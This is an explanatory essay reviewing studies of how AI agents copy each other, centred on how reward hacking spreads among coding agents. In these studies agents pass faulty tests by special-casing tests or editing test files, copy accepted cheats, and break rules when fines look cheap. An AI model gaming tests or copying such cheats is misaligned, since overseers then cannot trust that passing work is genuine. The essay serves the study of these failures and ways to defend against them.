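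Temporary pressure can also change a group's position permanently. In the example above, the theory predicts that about 20 agents that always support B could switch a group of 50 from A to B, and that the group would keep supporting B after they left. In one experiment, 35 such agents permanently switched a group of 50 from "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification". With renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 agents produced only a temporary change. For some other pairs, fewer than 10% were enough for a permanent change.

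*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found even larger differences between conventions. Its agents tried to agree on a word, as in the human experiments where a committed quarter of the group could change everyone's choice. For one pair of words, groups using a DeepSeek model switched when 3% of agents insisted on the new word, but switching back took more than 63%. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that in groups that mix models, the stronger model's convention takes over.

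### How general is this conformity?

The agents on the wiki copied slightly less than proportionally, which corresponds roughly to a β just below 1. Such copying produces fashions, but it doesn't trap a group indefinitely in a choice its members lean against. The conformity experiment probably encouraged agents to follow the majority, because it gave them no information except a list of opinions. They also had to answer immediately, with little or no reasoning. The S-shaped curve appeared with all five versions of the instructions the researchers tried, but the wording could change which opinion pairs got stuck.

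In that study, "misaligned" means contrary to the group's leaning, which isn't always harmful. Some of the pairs, such as cats and dogs, were harmless.

Agents that exchange reasons often correct each other. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated about 10,000 groups of agents that repeatedly sent each other short arguments. On mathematics questions, majorities switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong, and agents with the correct answer had more influence. On political statements, which had no correct answer, groups that changed sides moved from left to right more often than the reverse.

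Researchers disagree about whether stronger models conform more. An earlier paper, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), used the same formula but with no leaning toward any option, because the options were meaningless. Groups of 50 agents always reached agreement when they ran on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus, and never did when they ran on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku. The conformity study also found that larger models usually followed the majority more.

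In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) found the opposite. They adapted the Music Lab experiment, in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. Agents from 13 models read the lyrics of new songs and decided which to recommend. When they could see earlier recommendations, most groups moved further from their independent judgements than people had. But models that scored higher on general ability tests moved less, as did models that reasoned before answering, and GPT-5 came close to the human level.

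The two findings may be compatible. When an agent has only a list of opinions, a more capable model may be better at reading the list. When it has song lyrics, it can also judge the lyrics themselves. If this is right, strong models would be fairly resistant to a bad majority when they can check the matter themselves, and much less resistant when a convention is arbitrary. The comparison with people is loose, though, because the people listened to the songs and the agents only read the lyrics.

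### How far does the comparison with animals go?

Rogers and his successors modelled organisms that learn, reproduce and die. AI agents differ from them in ways that affect which predictions carry over.

Many agents are instances of the same model, so they can behave alike without copying each other. Nearly every agent in the grid game started in the centre before it had seen anyone else's choice. None of those matching starts counts as copying under the test used earlier, but an observer who saw only the choices might have mistaken them for extreme conformity.

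Identical agents also have less to learn from each other. If Ann and Bob in the tonic example were copies of one model that had read the same leaflet, their agreement should persuade Carol no more than a single hint would.

*Alignment by Socialization* identifies another risk of acting alike. Suppose all copies of an agent face the same conditions, caution pays off in 70% of periods and boldness in the other 30%, and copies that choose wrongly disappear. If every copy is cautious, the first bold period eliminates them all. In the long run, the number of copies grows fastest if 70% of them are cautious and 30% bold. This assumes that failure removes an agent for good, which is truer of animals than of software that a developer can restart.

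Agents also lack the lifetime fitness that determines the share of copiers in Rogers's model. An agent on the wiki disappeared after its test whether it passed or failed, and its tendency to copy came from its training. The theory therefore can't predict what share of agents will copy. Selection can still affect which AI models and instructions people use. In a simulation by Willis and colleagues, for example, users copied the choices of more successful users.

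Predictions about information carry over to AI better than predictions about reproduction do. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained series of models partly or wholly on text written by their predecessors. Simple word-prediction models that learned only from such text lost four-fifths of their rarer words in 12 generations. They kept about half of those words when a tenth of the text was freshly drawn from human writing.

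Le also invented a world of 2,000 facts, some of which changed between generations. The faster they changed, the more often the models gave outdated answers, which is consistent with Rogers's model. Some models inherited their predecessors' weights, a way of passing on learned knowledge that animals don't have. These models remembered more when nothing changed, but held on to more outdated facts when the world changed.

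Animals and people can choose whom to watch, such as a mother or a successful neighbour, but an agent often copies whatever text is in its context. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave two language models reports of people's behaviour that clearly revealed nothing about those people's preferences. The models' own choices still followed the reported behaviour.

*TerraLingua* (2026) notes that because agents' weights usually stay fixed while they work, any lasting change has to come from something outside them, such as a shared file. The wiki's pages served this purpose, typically staying up for about two weeks before a moderator deleted them. A newcomer to a village can ask an old fisherman about earlier customs, but hardly any agent on the wiki was more than a few hours old, so a new one could learn about earlier conventions only from an older page.

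## Does bad conduct spread from one AI agent to another?

The agents on the wiki mostly copied harmless things, such as names and wording, but agents can also copy a teammate's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which coding agents could pass a test only by breaking a rule in their instructions.

### A test that honest code couldn't pass

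Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests. One test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test. Vaid counted agents as cheating if they passed the faulty test by writing code to fit specific tests or by changing the test file.

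About four-fifths of the 20,111 agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of everyone's code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if not. In the first round this record was empty, yet 33% of agents cheated. The cause was a sentence in the team instructions explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When agents working alone read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and didn't read it.

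Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of this gap could arise because certain problems are easier to cheat on. Those problems would have more cheats in their records, and agents working on them would cheat more often whatever they saw. A later experiment avoided this by controlling how many accepted cheats each agent saw.

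| Model | No accepted cheats in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first example had most of the effect. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the commercial models, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### Permission or method?

Other agents could infer from an accepted cheat that the group tolerates cheating, and also learn how to do it.

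To separate these, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed what the record said about it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. The agents could still see the method, so this is good evidence that permission matters. A "rejected" label also reduced copying, but that result is harder to interpret because the label might mean either that the cheat is forbidden or that it doesn't work.

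The effect of the sentence about acceptance also suggests that agents cheated because they thought it was allowed. The sentence led many agents to cheat before they had seen anyone else do so, and they had to work out the method themselves. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, as in "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Models don't always write down their real reasons, so the experiments with labels are better evidence than these remarks.

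But permission can't be the whole explanation, since most agents copied the cheat even after it was condemned in the audit. Lone agents also cheated more after seeing an unattributed working cheat (12 of 60, compared with 4 of 60 without it). Telling them that it was a teammate's accepted work made no further difference. The example seems to have influenced these agents mainly by showing them how to cheat.

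Some agents cheated even when the record contained no cheating or approval of cheating, only evidence that honest work would fail. When the record showed six honest teammates failing the test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty.

### New problems and larger groups

Vaid next gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Both problems were in the same conversation, so the agents could still read the earlier cheat and their own response to it. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if the first agent had started with an empty record. Most of the increase therefore depended on what was still in the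 agent's context.

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. In every network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. On one programming problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

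The planted cheater can't have started all of the cheating. In the first of those rounds, about 21 of the 191 unplanted agents in each network (11%) cheated, but only six agents could see the planted cheater. Many of the others had probably seen honest code fail. The spread also depended heavily on the problem. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

As in the grid game, agents that run on the same model can also act alike without copying each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which such agents all defected at the same time. A shared model can't explain the results from Vaid's planted records, because the agents being compared ran on the same model and differed only in what they saw.

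### Cheating that begins in training

Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) instead used models that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. They trained small models on invented documents about weaknesses in a grader, then rewarded them for passing that grader, which the models learned to manipulate. The researchers counted a solution as a cheat only if it contained a known manipulation, passed the weak grader and failed a stricter one.

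They then let these models work with others without this training. In one test, the second model saw up to ten of the cheating model's accepted solutions to other problems. In another, the two shared a memory of past work and results. In a third, the cheating model wrote a plan in ordinary language for the second model to carry out. The table shows how often the second model cheated when the cheating model was a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

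| Second model | After ten code examples | With shared memory | Following a plan, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 29% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 14% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41% | 16% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 11% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | Not tested |

Some of the most capable models picked up cheating from a much smaller one. When an honest model wrote the plans, none of the models cheated on their single attempt. Cheats from a second model, based on Gemma 3, spread less through code. Hu and colleagues suggest this may be because those cheats looked unrelated to the task, whereas the Qwen model's looked like useful supporting code.

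Cheating can also win an agent more work. In a separate test, a model assigned each task to one of four coding agents after seeing their past code and test results. Several models chose the cheating agent more often than an honest version of the same agent, because its record looked better. Passing the tests was no longer a reliable sign of good work, which is a familiar problem with payoff-biased copying.

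### When does cheating keep spreading?

Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating would continue if the original cheater left. They considered a chain of agents in which each sees *k* accepted solutions from the agent before it.

Suppose a small share *x* of the accepted solutions are cheats. The chance that an agent sees a cheat among its *k* examples is then about *kx*. If it sees one, it cheats successfully with probability θ, so about *k*θ*x* of all attempts produce a new cheat. Honest attempts succeed with probability *u*. Among the solutions that pass to the next agent, the share of cheats is therefore about *k*θ*x*/*u*. Each step multiplies the share by

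*R* = *k*θ / *u*.

Cheating grows from a small start if this propagation factor is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

With five examples and a 10% chance of adopting the cheat, *R* is 0.5/*u*. If honest attempts succeed 40% of the time, *R* is 1.25, and cheats that begin as 2% of accepted work make up about 4% after three steps. If honest attempts succeed 80% of the time, *R* is about 0.63, and the share falls to about 0.5%. The agents are equally willing to cheat in both cases, but when more honest attempts succeed, fewer of the examples are cheats.

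The formula applies only when cheating is rare, and common cheating can sometimes spread further even when *R* is below 1. The formula also assumes that agents never cheat without seeing an example. Many of Vaid's agents cheated without seeing one, so keeping *R* below 1 wouldn't have eliminated cheating among them.

Hu and colleagues estimated *R* for Gemini 3.1 Pro on problems it usually failed. It was 3.40 (plausible range 1.44 to 6.34) when the cheats came with comments justifying them, and below 1 when they didn't. Over six steps, the justifications became more common and more persuasive, and the resulting code became more contagious. Qwen3-235B cheated 16% of the time when given ten examples from the original Gemma source, and 87% of the time when given ten from the end of the Gemini chain. A plausible explanation is that cheats with better justifications were copied more, so the justifications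 improved without anyone intending it.

The researchers also tested whether mixing correct solutions in with the agents' own could stop cheating from spreading. They predicted that cheating would stop growing when the added solutions made up about 53% of the candidates. Cheating grew when they added none, persisted at 36%, and faded at 53% and 69%. They ran only three chains at each level, but the results fit the formula well.

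### Why the two studies rank models differently

OpenAI's models readily copied cheats in Vaid's experiments, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.5 copied hardly any code, while Claude Opus 4.7 was among the models that copied most.

The studies tested different model versions, and newer Claude models may behave better. Claude Opus 5 already copied far less than Opus 4.7. The tasks also differed. In Vaid's experiments, honest code couldn't pass, and the instructions forbade cheating but offered a way to report the problem. Hu and colleagues used problems with correct solutions, and their instructions to the second model didn't explicitly forbid cheating. In their setup, a model that could solve most of the problems had little reason to cheat, but a model that usually follows explicit rules had less guidance.

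A low rate of copying can also mean that a model didn't understand the cheat or couldn't carry it out. Llama 3.3 70B copied none of the Qwen model's cheats from code, but it cheated on 16% of problems when given a plan for the cheat. Good conduct therefore probably doesn't fully explain why it didn't copy them from code. When its first attempt failed and it saw the error report, even GPT-5.5 went on to cheat in 15% of cases with three of the Qwen model's examples and 25% with ten.

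Claude Opus 5.5 could probably have cheated, since it identified and reported the faulty test every time. Developers testing a model for honesty should check whether it reports such faults, because the absence of cheating alone is weak evidence.

### Drift in social games

Bad influence may also change how models treat each other in games. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had three agents play five rounds of games such as the prisoner's dilemma, talking briefly before each decision. Before and after the game, the agents answered yes or no to statements about traits such as agreeableness and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people).

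In some games, all three players had the same instructions to be competitive. In others, one player also valued cooperation and another had permission to lie and win by any means. The table shows the change in the ordinary player's Machiavellianism score, which runs from 0 to 100. The last two columns show the results of attempts to prevent drift in the mixed groups.

| Model | Three ordinary players | Mixed group | Mixed group, instructions repeated | Mixed group, instructions and own traits repeated |
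|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −9 | −8 | +7 | −19 |

Only two of the four models became clearly more Machiavellian in the mixed groups. DeepSeek also drifted in that direction when no agent had malicious instructions, so competition itself may have caused part of the change.

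Repeating the instructions made matters worse. Chang and colleagues think this is because a model's instructions don't mention the good traits it already has. A simpler explanation may be that the instructions began by telling the agent to be competitive, and repeating them drew attention to that. Repeating an instruction to be honest might have a different effect.

The researchers tried to fix this by finding traits the model strongly endorsed before the game and reminding it of them before each turn, for example that it believes in treating people with kindness. This did better than repeating the instructions alone in 33 of 40 comparisons. However, the reminders came from the same collection of statements that the researchers used to measure the traits, so part of the improvement may just be agents giving answers consistent with what they had recently read. The method needs to be tested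 on what agents do, as well as on what they say about themselves.

### Spreading cooperation

If agents can influence each other for the worse, a well-behaved agent might improve a group. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, trained a copy of Qwen3-14B on cooperative arguments that a larger model had written. They placed this "seed" in a team with four ordinary copies. Over ten rounds, the team discussed whether to cooperate with a rival team and then voted.

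Teams cooperated in 24.8% of rounds without a seed and 62.2% with one. But a copy trained on general reasoning problems also raised cooperation, to about 41%, so the cooperative training may account for only about 21 points of the 37-percentage-point increase.

The seed worked mostly by persuasion. When it could say how it would vote but couldn't argue, cooperation fell to 38%. Some of the effect remained after Hsing and colleagues replaced the seeds with ordinary agents. Teams that three seeds had brought to full cooperation settled at 82.5%. The new teams could still see the previous round's results, so they may have been continuing a successful pattern rather than following a norm they had learned.

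Seeds had less influence when agents met only in pairs. In a trading game without seeds, ordinary agents completed 35% of trades with each other. Adding seeds barely changed this rate, which reached only 38% overall even when seeds made up half the population. The difference was larger later in the game, when ordinary agents completed 55% of these trades with that many seeds and 18% with none. An agent that addresses a whole team can influence everyone at once, but in pairs it has to start again with each partner.

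The same method can spread bad conduct. In a group of Llama agents, a seed trained to argue against cooperation reduced the cooperation rate from 62% to 13%. A developer who lets agents persuade each other therefore also needs to know who trained the persuasive ones.

### Review, warnings and hidden tests

Review works much better if it hides cheats from other agents. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected ones stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting the rejected cheats would have prevented the later cheating.

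Hu and colleagues calculate what should happen if only approved work reaches the next agent. The propagation factor becomes

*R* × (share of cheats approved) / (share of honest solutions approved).

A reviewer that approves 30% of cheats and 90% of honest solutions would reduce an *R* of 1.25 to 0.42, so cheating would fade. It would reduce an *R* of 3.40 to only 1.13, so cheating would still grow.

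Every reviewer tested reduced the number of cheats that got through, and several stopped nearly all of them, but the strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers approved more cheats when told that the code had passed the automated tests, so it is better to withhold that information. Asking agents to check their own work reduced cheating for every model tested but rarely ended it.

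Warning other agents takes little effort and can reduce cheating, but the warning has to come early. In Vaid's teams, an honest agent's chat message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did so if the record already marked it as accepted. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. An honest agent's note in the record made almost no difference, perhaps because it was easier to overlook than a chat message.

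A warning also requires some agent to notice the fault, and a mistaken warning could stop good work. Developers who already know that a test is faulty can say so themselves in a note. Such a note roughly halved copying by GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Terra, but reduced it only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

News of a penalty can also increase compliance. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, told purchasing agents about a regulation that favoured suppliers costing nearly twice as much as others. When fines were small and unlikely, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, but this rose to 92% after it read that a peer had been fined. The compliance of GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant of the 12 models, hardly changed. News that a peer had escaped punishment clearly reduced compliance in only two models.

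But in Vaid's experiment, 68% of agents copied a cheat even after reading that the cheater had been penalised. Those agents had no honest way to pass, whereas the purchasing agents could always choose a compliant supplier. Mentioning penalties can also reduce compliance. Okamoto and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed a strictly worded rule, but complied only 34% of the time once they added a small, unlikely fine. It seems to have treated the fine as a price and weighed it against the savings.

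Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests. This could remove both the approval for cheating and the reason to cheat, because a cheat written for the visible tests would usually fail and correct code would pass. The experiments didn't test this, and someone would have to write reliable tests and keep them secret from the agents. If a hidden test contained the same mistake as the visible one, honest agents would still fail.
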